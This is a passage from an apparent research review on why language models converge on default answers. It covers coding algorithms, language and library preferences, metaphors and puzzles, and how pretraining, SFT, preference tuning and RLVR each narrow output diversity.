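For Gemma 4 31B, naming the two paradigms worked less well than asking for something different. To see why, Jangra and Muresan used half of the independent solutions to identify which paradigm was the default, then looked at the steered solutions for each paradigm separately. Requests for the default paradigm produced it 93.8% of the time, barely more than the 91.5% without steering. Requests for the other paradigm raised its share from 15.4% to 34.7%, so about two-thirds of those solutions still did not follow the instruction.

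There are several possible reasons. The less common approach may be harder to apply to that problem, three labels give little detail about an algorithm, and the labelling model makes mistakes. Jangra and Muresan did not give people the same labels, so nobody knows how often a skilled programmer would have succeeded. An instruction to build a leaky bucket should be much easier to follow, because it has a name and a standard design.

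### Rewriting one program 300 times

Some search systems use a language model to change a program repeatedly, and keep the versions that perform best. If the results all look alike, either the model or the selection could be responsible. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed the selection by using every valid new version as the starting point for the next change, for 300 steps.

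The programs were written in a small language for moving an agent around a grid. Gurkan and colleagues counted how many different programs and skeletons each chain produced. A skeleton keeps a program's structure but replaces the details with placeholders, so changing "turn left" to "turn right" creates a new program with the same skeleton.

The first experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, which made 150 chains. The model produced fewer than 100 different programs in 71% of the chains and fewer than 20 skeletons in 87%. The median was about 10 skeletons. Classical genetic programming, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain, so the small language did not cause the model's lack of variety.

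The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Over 30 repeated chains, "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 52 programs and 1.7 skeletons. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 269 and 140, about the same as the classical method. The instructions therefore explain part of the contrast with genetic programming, since a model asked for a small mutation has good reason to leave the structure alone. Small changes could still have added up over 300 steps, but often they did not. In one representative chain, the model spent most of the steps alternating between the same two programs.

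Gurkan and colleagues then tested seven models with four of the wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs and one skeleton in a chain. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 301 different programs (the starting program and one from each of the 300 changes) and 225 skeletons. The ranking of models by variety barely changed between wordings. Both models tested with and without reasoning were more varied with it.

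Each combination of model and wording had only one chain, so the exact order is uncertain. But repeated chains with Gemini gave consistent results, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 6 versus 301.

### Puzzles with no best answer

A programmer might choose the same algorithm every time because it is the best one. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) largely avoided this explanation by using small puzzles with three to eight equally scored correct answers. In the main experiment, 104 adults in the United States attempted 100 puzzles, and three recent models answered each puzzle 100 times. The prompt asked the models for the first correct answer that came to mind.

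For each puzzle, the researchers divided the entropy of the correct answers by its maximum possible value. The result is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 if all the correct answers are equally common.

| Puzzle | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Find a shortest path through a maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
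| Place rooks so that none attacks another | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Find a cell that must be safe, or must be a mine | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Find a legal cell for a Sudoku digit | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

For a puzzle with four correct answers, where one is the favourite and the other three are equally common, GPT's average of 0.29 would mean choosing the favourite about 91% of the time. The human average of 0.82 would mean choosing it about 58% of the time.

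How much less varied the models' choices are than people's depends on the puzzle. GPT almost always chose the same Sudoku cell, while people's choices were spread almost evenly. In the arithmetic puzzles, people had favourites too, and Gemini's choices were nearly as varied as theirs.

These scores compare one model answering 100 times with about 100 different people, which favours the people. Wang and colleagues also compared the models with each other, using the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into another. The distance was 0.32 to 0.38 between models and 0.45 to 0.54 between models and people. Any two models had the same most common answer on 54% to 68% of the puzzles, whereas each model matched the human favourite on 43%. The models therefore resemble each other more than they resemble people, but any two of them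 still often had different favourites.

Neither telling the models to answer as a human participant would nor raising their reasoning setting consistently made their answers more varied. Mirroring the board changed the models' answers considerably, even after the researchers matched up the corresponding cells, but it changed people's answers little. Some of the models' defaults may therefore depend on a cell's position on the board rather than its role in the puzzle.

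### Programming languages and libraries

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on requests that left open the choice of programming language or libraries (packages of ready-made code). Across six sets of standard coding tasks, the models used Python for 90% to 97% of tasks.

Python is a reasonable choice for a short exercise, so the researchers also described five projects for which it is usually considered a poor choice because speed or control over memory matters. They asked each model to write the initial code 100 times. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. Seven of the eight models used it most often for a low-latency trading platform, where small delays are costly. No model used Rust, a language designed for fast and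 memory-safe programs.

When Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language that the model used most often in only 7 of the 40 cases. A model can therefore default to one language in its code even when it recommends another.

A model can repeat its own choice without agreeing with other models. In one of the projects, a web server that handles many requests at once, five models mostly used JavaScript, two used Python and one used Go. Most of them chose their usual language in at least 94 of 100 runs.

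Python was also less dominant in AixBench, a set of tasks whose reference solutions are in Java. Two Claude models used Java more often than Python on these tasks. The researchers had removed every task that named a language, but the remaining descriptions may still have hinted at Java.

The choice of libraries was similarly narrow. Each of the eight models used SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its responses to a database project. For a web server in Python, 88% of responses used Flask and 9% used FastAPI, a newer alternative that has been growing faster. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in responses to 192 of the 305 benchmark tasks whose reference solution did not need it. The prompt for those tasks required an external library, which may have encouraged the use of NumPy. However, the researchers found similar preferences with less strict wordings.

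Responses varied more for distributed computing, where a program runs on several machines. Dask was the most common library but appeared in only 52% of responses. Sampling settings may explain some of the differences between models, because the open models ran at lower default temperatures than the closed ones and repeated themselves more.

### Tools chosen by coding agents

A coding agent can install tools and connect them to a project, so its default may end up in the finished product. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's agent 2,430 open-ended requests in real projects without naming any tools. The study covered three models, four types of project and 20 categories of tool. The most common answer was to write custom code, which came up in 12 of the categories. When asked for feature flags, which let a developer switch parts of a product on or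 off, the agent built its own system instead of recommending an existing service.

*What Fable Actually Chooses*, Amplifying's follow-up on a newer model, found that custom code made up 21.4% of choices. When the model named a tool, it always chose Stripe for payments and GitHub Actions for automated testing and release. But in 13 of the 20 categories, the most common choice changed with the other technology in the project. An existing project is part of the prompt, so these results combine the model's prior with what the project's files suggest.

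Different agents also make different choices. Armature ran 16,893 sessions with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor in 75 projects, according to a summary on the blog of the software vendor Pinggy. When asked to add a voice agent, Claude Code chose Twilio, Codex chose OpenAI's own service and Cursor chose Vapi. For payments, however, the agents chose Stripe nine times out of ten.

All three agents chose the same tool in 42% of cases, which Pinggy describes as rare agreement. But even if each agent independently chose the same leading tool three times out of four, all three would choose it in only 42% of cases.

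## Which stage of training produces the default?

For several years, researchers mostly blamed preference tuning. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that had gone through SFT and trained it further with RLHF. RLHF made the model's summaries less varied in both wording and meaning, according to Shypula, Li and colleagues in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025). But Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of variety when the model followed general instructions, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

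West and Potts stated the broader version of this view in the title of their 2025 paper, "Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity". An aligned model here is one that has been through the later stages of training. Because several stages separate a base model from a finished one, comparing the two can't show which stage made the difference. West later co-wrote a paper that follows models from one stage to the next, and its results complicate the conclusion.

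### Similarity after each stage

Some developers publish a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, after every training stage. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) used the checkpoints of two model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, while OLMo 3 has its own. In both, the second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model.

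Each checkpoint answered the 100 requests from the Hivemind study 50 times, using that study's sampling settings. The table shows the average similarity between a checkpoint's answers to the same request.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

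The answers were already similar after SFT, before the models had seen any preference data. The requests with the most uniform answers were largely the same at every stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between consecutive stages. The paper prints one metaphor about time from each of the four models at each of the three stages, and all twelve compare time to a river.

Fortier and colleagues describe the later increases as modest, which fits the OLMo models better than the Tülu models. Subtracting each figure from 1 gives the average distance between answers. DPO reduced this distance by 13% to 15% in the OLMo models but by about a third in the Tülu models. The Tülu figures after SFT, 0.71 and 0.73, are close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers that express different ideas, so the Tülu models may have had a fair amount of variety left when preference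 tuning began.

The comparison also starts at SFT, because base models need special prompts before they give usable answers. It therefore can't show whether SFT created the convergence or exposed preferences that the base model already had.

### Thirty examples and one sandwich

To separate these explanations, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model themselves. They started with 950 general examples from LIMA, a small set of requests and good answers that contains no requests for metaphors. They added 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]", where the vehicle is the thing the topic is compared to. None of the 30 was about the five topics in the test or used a vehicle that might have influenced the result.

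The researchers then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each of the five topics. The most common were a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt, a map for language and a compass for hope. On average, the most common metaphor appeared in 39% of the answers, although the share was much lower for some topics than for others. The added examples taught the model what a metaphor should look like, but they can't have taught it to compare time to a river. Another sentence pattern, "Like [vehicle], [topic] is", produced similar top metaphors, but the answers agreed less.

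The next experiment added one metaphor per topic to the training examples and tested the model with the same request. When the added metaphor used the vehicle the model already used most for that topic, that vehicle's average share rose from 39% to 69%, with a range of 48% to 92% across topics. When it used the model's sixth most common vehicle, such as a thief for time, that vehicle's share reached only 1% to 12%.

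The researchers also trained the model on food metaphors, which it had never used. One training example began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". Afterwards the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers and never to a sandwich. None of the other food metaphors became common either. The results were similar when the researchers trained all the model's weights instead of a small added set, though an extra photograph metaphor then did not make photographs more common.

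Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their last test suggests a weaker conclusion, because the model adopted the sandwich example when five to seven copies of it made up less than 1% of a training set of about a thousand examples. Developers' own sets can contain millions of examples, and a stock answer could appear in them many times. The experiment shows that strengthening an existing preference takes much less data than creating a new one.

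### Defaults in base models

If the preferences come from pretraining, a base model should show them too. Fortier and colleagues tested three base models with three kinds of prompt. The basic prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", which the model completed. The few-shot prompt first listed three well-known metaphors, including "Life is a journey with no final destination". The assistant prompt was the basic one with "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it.

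Under the basic prompt, the metaphors for time varied and included a rubber band and a worm. Under the assistant prompt, each model gave one metaphor clearly more often than any other for most topics. The table shows the most common vehicle and its share of 100 answers.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
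| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

This is the best evidence in the paper that strong defaults can exist before any instruction training. "Sure! Happy to help." doesn't mention rivers or thieves, so the preference must come from the model. The contrast with the basic prompt is less certain, because many of that prompt's completions did not follow the expected pattern, and the program that extracted the vehicles often worked poorly on them.

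The few-shot results are harder to interpret, because familiar examples may encourage familiar answers. In a follow-up with the Llama model, 99% of the answers compared time to a river or a thief when the prompt contained one set of common metaphors. With three less conventional examples, 29% did, and the rest compared time to 26 other things. Part of the convergence under the few-shot prompt is therefore instruction-driven, as this report uses the term.

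A base model's assistant-style preferences may come partly from earlier chatbots, whose text can appear in recent pretraining data. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged with less prompting because it had seen more instruction-like text. If so, some of what looks like an effect of pretraining could be a default copied from an older model. Running the same test on a base model trained only on text from before chatbots would help settle this.

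The base Llama model's most common vehicle changed for three of the five topics between the assistant prompt and the researchers' own fine-tuning: from a time machine to a photograph, from a bridge to a map, and from a light to a compass. A base model seems to have several strong associations, and later training affects which of them becomes the default.

### The default is often not the most frequent word

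Vigraham explains the token bucket default as the answer that appears most often in the training text. But Fortier and colleagues report that, in a preliminary analysis, frequency in the pretraining corpus could not by itself predict which answers the models converged on. They give no data for this and did not analyse the corpora directly, so on its own the finding is only a reason for caution about the frequency explanation.

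*The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models in 96 categories, such as vegetables and deserts, and compared them with word frequencies in several collections of text. In only 14 categories was the models' most common answer also the one that appears most often in text. "Potato" is about three times as frequent as "carrot" in ordinary text, yet 92% of the models' 828 vegetable answers were "carrot" and 4 were "potato".

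Within a category, more frequent words still tended to be more common answers, with an average correlation of 0.30. But frequency did not explain how strong the defaults were. If models chose among the same words in proportion to their frequency, the most common answer would have an average share of 12%, but its actual average share was 63%.

These results rule out only a simple version of the frequency explanation. People write "potato" in recipes and shopping lists, where nobody has asked for an example of a vegetable. A model learns which words follow which contexts, so the relevant frequency is how often "carrot" appears as an answer to that request. Jangra and Muresan's contest problems are a closer test, because the models' approaches were compared with people's approaches to the same problem, and the models tended to favour the ones people had chosen most often. For the token bucket,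 the relevant frequency is how often people choose it when they explain or build a rate limiter.

A model that has learned the right frequencies may still not answer in proportion to them. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models to name US states. When the prompt asked for a list with probabilities, the averages from Claude Sonnet 4 closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. When asked directly for a state, models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas, so moderate differences in frequency had become a strong preference.

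### Where the Olmo models lose their variety

The metaphor experiments were small. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models over 15 tasks, including code, maths, summaries and stories, and they used the base model as their starting point. Olmo's developers trained that base model along three separate lines:

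- The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions that two other models had written, then went through DPO and RLVR.
- The Instruct line continued from the Think model's SFT checkpoint with 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by its own DPO and RLVR.
- The RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning.

The table shows how each stage changed the average embedding distance between 16 answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

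| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The same kind of training therefore had different effects in different lines. DPO removed little variety from the Think model, which had already lost most of it, and much more from the Instruct model. SFT on the broader examples restored some of the Instruct line's variety, raising it from 38% of the base model's level at the starting checkpoint to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, and advise against fine-tuning on the output of only one or two models. They acknowledge that retraining a model that has already narrowed may have its own effects, and the two lines differ in more than the number of sources.

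Skobelev and colleagues provide more direct evidence that SFT does not have to narrow a model. They fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large surveys and on human solutions to programming problems. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match, so a ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as people do. On the programming problems, where they compared the structural similarity of the code, the models started at ratios between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than people and others less. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. SFT teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, so with enough data the model's variety approaches that of the examples, whether they are narrow or broad.

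Both stage-by-stage studies find that answers are already much alike after SFT, that DPO makes them more alike by an amount that depends on the model, and that the final RLVR stage changes the average little. They disagree about SFT. Karouzos and colleagues treat the drop in variety from the base model as a loss caused by the training data, whereas Fortier and colleagues think that SFT mainly reveals what was already there and doubt that more varied examples would solve the problem. Part of the disagreement is probably about how varied a base model is to begin with. A base model can continue a request as a forum thread, an exam paper or a chatbot's reply, and SFT removes most of that uncertainty. Starting the reply with "Sure! Happy to help." removes some of it without any training. The distance measure used by Karouzos and colleagues would register this reduced uncertainty as lost variety,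 even if the model's preferences among actual answers stayed the same.

The studies are closer than they appear on whether broader SFT data preserves variety. The Think and Instruct lines had very different SFT data but ended with almost the same amount of variety, 38% and 34%. Broader examples delayed the loss but did not prevent it.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement with correct answers only. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained. The share was 38% on MBPP, a similar set, 57% to 64% on maths problems, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. On short coding exercises, much of the base model's lost variety was therefore code that didn't work, although the Think model's correct programs were still very similar in structure.

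### How preference tuning sharpens a prior

Preference tuning pulls in two directions. It rewards answers that score well, and it usually penalises the model for moving too far from where it started, so that it doesn't forget how to write. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, p(y) the probability after tuning, and r(y) the reward. The aim is to maximise

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p₀(y)].

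The second sum, called the KL divergence, measures how far the tuned model has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that r(y) − β ln[p(y) / p₀(y)] has the same value for every answer, and rearranging gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same solution by a different method.

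If three designs earn equal rewards, the exponential term is the same for all of them, so their relative shares do not change. A prior of 60%, 30% and 10% stays as it is. Preference tuning narrows the choice among good answers only if their rewards differ, but a small difference can be enough. Suppose two designs start out equally likely and score 0.8 and 0.7. The higher-scoring design becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.01.

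Zhang and colleagues propose a reason why rewards would differ even among equally good answers. Psychologists have long found that people prefer things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters do this with text, the reward contains a bonus for being typical, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. They represent it with the starting model's own log probability, since a base model gives high probabilities to typical text:

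r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln p₀(y).

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the weight of the bias. Substituting this into the solution turns the bonus into an extra power of p₀:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β).

When the answers are equally good, only the first part matters. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001, and dividing by their total gives about 0.89, 0.11 and 0.004. The effective number of answers falls from 2.2 to 1.3. This is the change a temperature of one third would make, except that it applies to whole answers and is now part of the model.

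The evidence that raters have this bias comes from HelpSteer, a set of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that raters tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero.

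Correctness is only one part of quality, though. A typical answer may also be clearer or better organised, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. The estimate of α also can't go directly into the formula, because the researchers calculated it from the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The data support a positive bias but do not show how much of a model's convergence it explains.

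The formula also can't change which answer is most likely, because raising probabilities to a power only makes the leading answer more likely. Typicality bias could turn a slight preference for the token bucket into a near certainty, but it couldn't replace a leaky bucket with a token bucket unless raters also thought the token bucket was better.

### Form and meaning in code

Shypula and colleagues tested how preference tuning affects the programs that models write. They turned 108 contest problems into open-ended tasks by keeping the description of the input and removing the goal, so a model could write any function that used the data. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. The researchers counted a program as valid if it ran without errors, and counted two programs as having the same meaning if they gave the same outputs on every test input.

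The preference-tuned models wrote programs that varied less in wording and structure than those from SFT models in the same families. But for a fixed number of attempts, the programs that ran varied more in meaning, so preference tuning seemed to reduce variety only in form.

A user who asks for 32 programs and keeps the ones that run gets more variety from a preference-tuned model because more of its programs work. But when Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs, two programs from a preference-tuned model were more likely to do the same thing than two from a model without preference tuning. The differences in wording and structure between the models were no longer statistically significant.

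"Meaning" here refers only to a program's outputs. Two sorting functions with different algorithms return the same list, so they count as identical in meaning and different only in form. For someone choosing an algorithm, a loss of structural variety may be the more important result.

### When every correct answer earns the same reward

RLVR avoids typicality bias because a program gives the reward, usually the same one for every correct answer. That should let a model keep several solutions, but it doesn't encourage variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that even perfect training would often produce a narrow model. As in preference tuning, equal rewards leave the relative shares of the correct answers unchanged, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the lack of variety to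 the goal developers set, not to a fault in the training method.

This explains why RLVR would preserve a default, but not why it would strengthen one. Explaining that requires looking at the path of training as well as its ideal end point, especially since some developers, including Olmo's, drop the penalty. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct answers earns the maximum reward, so the goal no longer determines which mixture the model ends up with.

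d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe a feedback loop. The model learns from its own attempts, so a solution with a small early lead appears more often, earns more reward in total and becomes more likely still. A rare solution hardly ever appears in the attempts, so training has little chance to reinforce it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the same pressure to the aim of maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as something that only pushes against it.

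An invented example shows how strong the loop can be. Suppose 30% of a model's designs are working token buckets, 10% are working leaky buckets, and 60% fail their tests. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable score for each kind of design. Each training step raises a working design's score in proportion to that design's share of all attempts multiplied by the share of all attempts that fail. At the start, the token bucket's score rises by 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 units, and the leaky bucket's rises by 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06.

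If training had only removed the failures, token buckets would still make up 75% of the working designs. With many small steps of this kind and no penalty, they make up 95% by the time 98% of the designs work. A real model is much more complicated, because a change that affects one answer also affects others, but the example shows that training can favor one answer over another even when it rewards both equally.

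d'Aliberti and colleagues measured the effect with puzzles whose solutions a program can both check and tell apart. The puzzles came from five areas, which included colouring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic and writing Python functions. The researchers' measure was the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. This makes it independent of how often the model is right.

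Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three versions of RLVR in each of five areas, and repeated each combination five times. Correct answers became less varied in 14 of the 15 combinations. The largest change was in Python. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After one version of RLVR, it did so for as few as 22.

RLVR appears much less harmful in the results of Karouzos and colleagues, whose RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety. But d'Aliberti and colleagues tested the model on the kind of puzzle it had trained on and counted only correct solutions, whereas the 93% is an average over 15 tasks, most of them unlike the training problems, and includes wrong answers. The RL-Zero model trained on code kept 88%, compared with 99% for the one trained on following instructions. In the Instruct line, RLVR removed variety equal to 37% of the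 base model's on one set of school maths problems. RLVR seems to narrow a model most on the tasks it rewards.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. These answered 99% of the questions at the first three difficulty levels correctly, but averaged fewer than 1.5 effective solutions per problem, even though some problems had hundreds. On one set of graph-colouring problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, and 95% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. These models had gone through every stage of their developers' training before the test, so the result can't show how much RLVR contributed.

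Different models often settled on different solutions, and combining two models' answers covered more solutions than either model did alone. A feedback loop that strengthens whichever answer is ahead can make each model repeat itself without making the models agree. They would agree only if they started with the same answer ahead, for example because they learned from similar pretraining text or from examples written by the same models.

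## Are the other answers lost, or only rarely chosen?

A model that always builds a token bucket may have lost the ability to build the other four designs, or it may still be able to build them but never do so. Only more training can restore a lost ability, but a different prompt may be enough to get designs the model can still produce, and a user can write one without access to the model's weights.

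Asking the same question many times can't show whether the other answers are lost or only rarely chosen. d'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for 512 answers to each of a sample of their puzzles, and the number of different solutions levelled off far below the number known to exist. The Python problems have several hundred solutions on average, but 512 attempts produced between one and four. An answer that never appears in 512 attempts could still have a probability of up to about 0.6%, though, and the count doesn't show whether the model could produce it if required to. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual questions, describes an extreme case where a model knew an answer perfectly but was very unlikely to give it even once in repeated sampling.

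### Testing with a hint

A better test is to give the model a hint about the missing answer. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked six open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) to name words from their definitions. When a model failed to produce a word in 21 attempts, the researchers gave it the word's first letter. For example, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times to a definition of "unilateralism". When given the letter u, it produced the right word in all 20 new attempts.

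Some of these words might have appeared anyway with more attempts, so the researchers also ran 20 more attempts without the letter. Compared with these retries, the correct letter raised the success rate in English by 50 percentage points, and a wrong letter lowered it. The models could therefore still produce many of the missing words. But the letter may have helped a model search for a word that fits, not just recall one, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

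*Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) applies the same idea to problems with several correct answers. As an invented example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each need a different desk, the desks are numbered 1 to 3, and Cleo can't have desk 3. Four arrangements work. If a model always gives the same one, we can add the fact that Ben has desk 2, which leaves only the arrangement with Ana at desk 3 and Cleo at desk 1. If it then gives that arrangement, the model had not lost it. Hou and Tang call this method cueing.

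Their main puzzles are larger versions of the same thing. In the 72 symbolic puzzles, five items, E1 to E5, each take a different value from V1 to V5, and a list of facts such as "E1 is not in V2" leaves exactly two, four or six solutions. Another 48 puzzles come from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles about who lives in which house. The researchers removed clues from these until each had two to four solutions. Six open-weight models from four developers answered each puzzle 32 times, with instructions in the prompt that any valid solution was acceptable.

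All six models had strong defaults. If a model chose evenly among the solutions to a symbolic puzzle with six solutions, the most common one would make up about 26% of 32 answers by chance. Its actual share was 28 to 47 percentage points higher. The models also tended to share their defaults. Any two models had the same default on 63% to 91% of the symbolic puzzles and 66% to 95% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, compared with about 30% and 39% by chance. The agreement was clearly above chance in all 15 pairs.

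To compare free answers with cued ones, Hou and Tang ranked each symbolic puzzle's solutions by how soon a simple search would reach them. On puzzles with six solutions, the three models they studied most closely gave the last-ranked one in only 4% to 10% of free answers. When cued, they gave the intended solution 95% to 100% of the time, whatever its rank. Two models added later succeeded on all 2,304 of their cued requests. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, cues worked about as well for the other solutions as for the default.

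A cue also makes a puzzle easier. Most symbolic solutions needed only one added fact, which left the model to work out the other four values, but half of the solutions to the six-solution puzzles needed at least two. Cued success therefore shows that a model can reach a solution, not that it considered that solution when answering freely. Another test avoided this problem by asking four of the models only for "a different solution" after their first. Their first two answers covered 56% to 75% of the solutions on average, more than the answers to two separate requests did.

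Hou and Tang also cued three checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think, taken after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Cued success was above 99% at every stage, so the later training had not removed the alternatives on these puzzles.

### Which answer wins

A model may be able to produce all the solutions and still default to one. Hou and Tang propose that models behave as if they search in a fixed order and report the first complete solution they find. The search fills in one item at a time, tries that item's possible values in the order the prompt lists them, and backs up when none fits.

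The result depends on which item comes first. In the desk puzzle, a search in name order puts Ana at desk 1 and Ben at desk 2. That leaves only desk 3 for Cleo, who can't have it, so the search backs up, moves Ben to desk 3 and gives desk 2 to Cleo. Another search starts with the person who has the fewest options. Cleo has two and the others have three, so Cleo gets desk 1, then Ana gets desk 2 and Ben desk 3. If the prompt lists the desks in reverse, both searches end somewhere else, and between them they reach all four solutions:

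| Order of people | Desks listed as 1, 2, 3 | Desks listed as 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| By name: Ana, Ben, Cleo | Ana 1, Ben 3, Cleo 2 | Ana 3, Ben 2, Cleo 1 |
| Fewest options first: Cleo, Ana, Ben | Ana 2, Ben 3, Cleo 1 | Ana 3, Ben 1, Cleo 2 |

Programs that solve such puzzles often start with the most constrained item, because that reveals dead ends early. The models' defaults mostly matched this kind of search.

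Hou and Tang had found the pattern in answers they already had, so they tested it on 48 new puzzles, each in four versions, and fixed their predictions before collecting any answers. Where the "fewest options first" and name-order searches predicted different solutions, answers matched "fewest options first" more often in all six models, by 26 to 45 percentage points. In the three main models, 42% to 48% of answers matched "fewest options first" and 11% to 16% matched name order. Name order is a weak comparison because it did about as well as any other leftover solution would. Chance is a more demanding one. The "fewest options first" solution was the most common valid answer in 63% to 69% of the versions, while a random guess would have picked the most common answer in about 21%.

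In these puzzles, the item with the fewest options is also the one mentioned most often, since each fact rules out one value. The models might therefore be starting with the item mentioned most. The researchers repeated some facts in different words, which added mentions without removing options, and all four models in this test still followed the number of options. But when a single fact such as "E4 is V1 or V5" gave an item both the fewest options and the fewest mentions, only OpenAI's two gpt-oss models clearly followed the number of options. The fewest-options rule also leaves many answers unexplained. In a statistical model that combined eight search procedures with random choice, the procedures accounted for only 52% to 80% of the answers.

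The explanation also predicts that changing the order should change the default. Reversing the order of the values, along with the order in which each item's facts listed them, raised the share of the newly predicted solution by 42 to 49 points in the three main models. Nearly all of this increase came from reversing the list of values. This is consistent with a search, which has to check every fact anyway but tries the values one at a time. On ZebraLogic, reversing the value lists had an effect of 30 to 52 points in all six models. Explicit instructions to search in a given order also moved answers towards the solution that order reaches first. The shift was 39 to 91 points on the symbolic puzzles, when the instructions fixed the order of both items and values, and 27 to 80 points on ZebraLogic.

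These results make it harder to separate prior-driven from instruction-driven convergence. The original prompt recommends no solution and states that any will do, so by the usual test the default is prior-driven. Yet the order of a list in that prompt partly determines which solution the models choose. The models seem to have learned in training to search in order, and the prompt supplies the order. This would also explain why different models agree. When Hou and Tang relabelled the values, pairs of the main models moved to the same new default on 64% to 75% of the puzzles, which they could not have done if each were just recalling a fixed answer.

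The search rule describes the models' answers, not how they compute them, but their written reasoning suggests that they settle on an answer gradually. The researchers cut off some of the reasoning at different points and had the model continue from each cut 16 times. For a typical puzzle, the share of continuations that reached the original answer didn't get to 90% until the cut was 40% to 80% of the way through. The share rose by 11 to 44 percentage points around the step where the model first tried out a value ("Suppose E4 = V2"), which is an example of a forking path.

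### Shuffling the order

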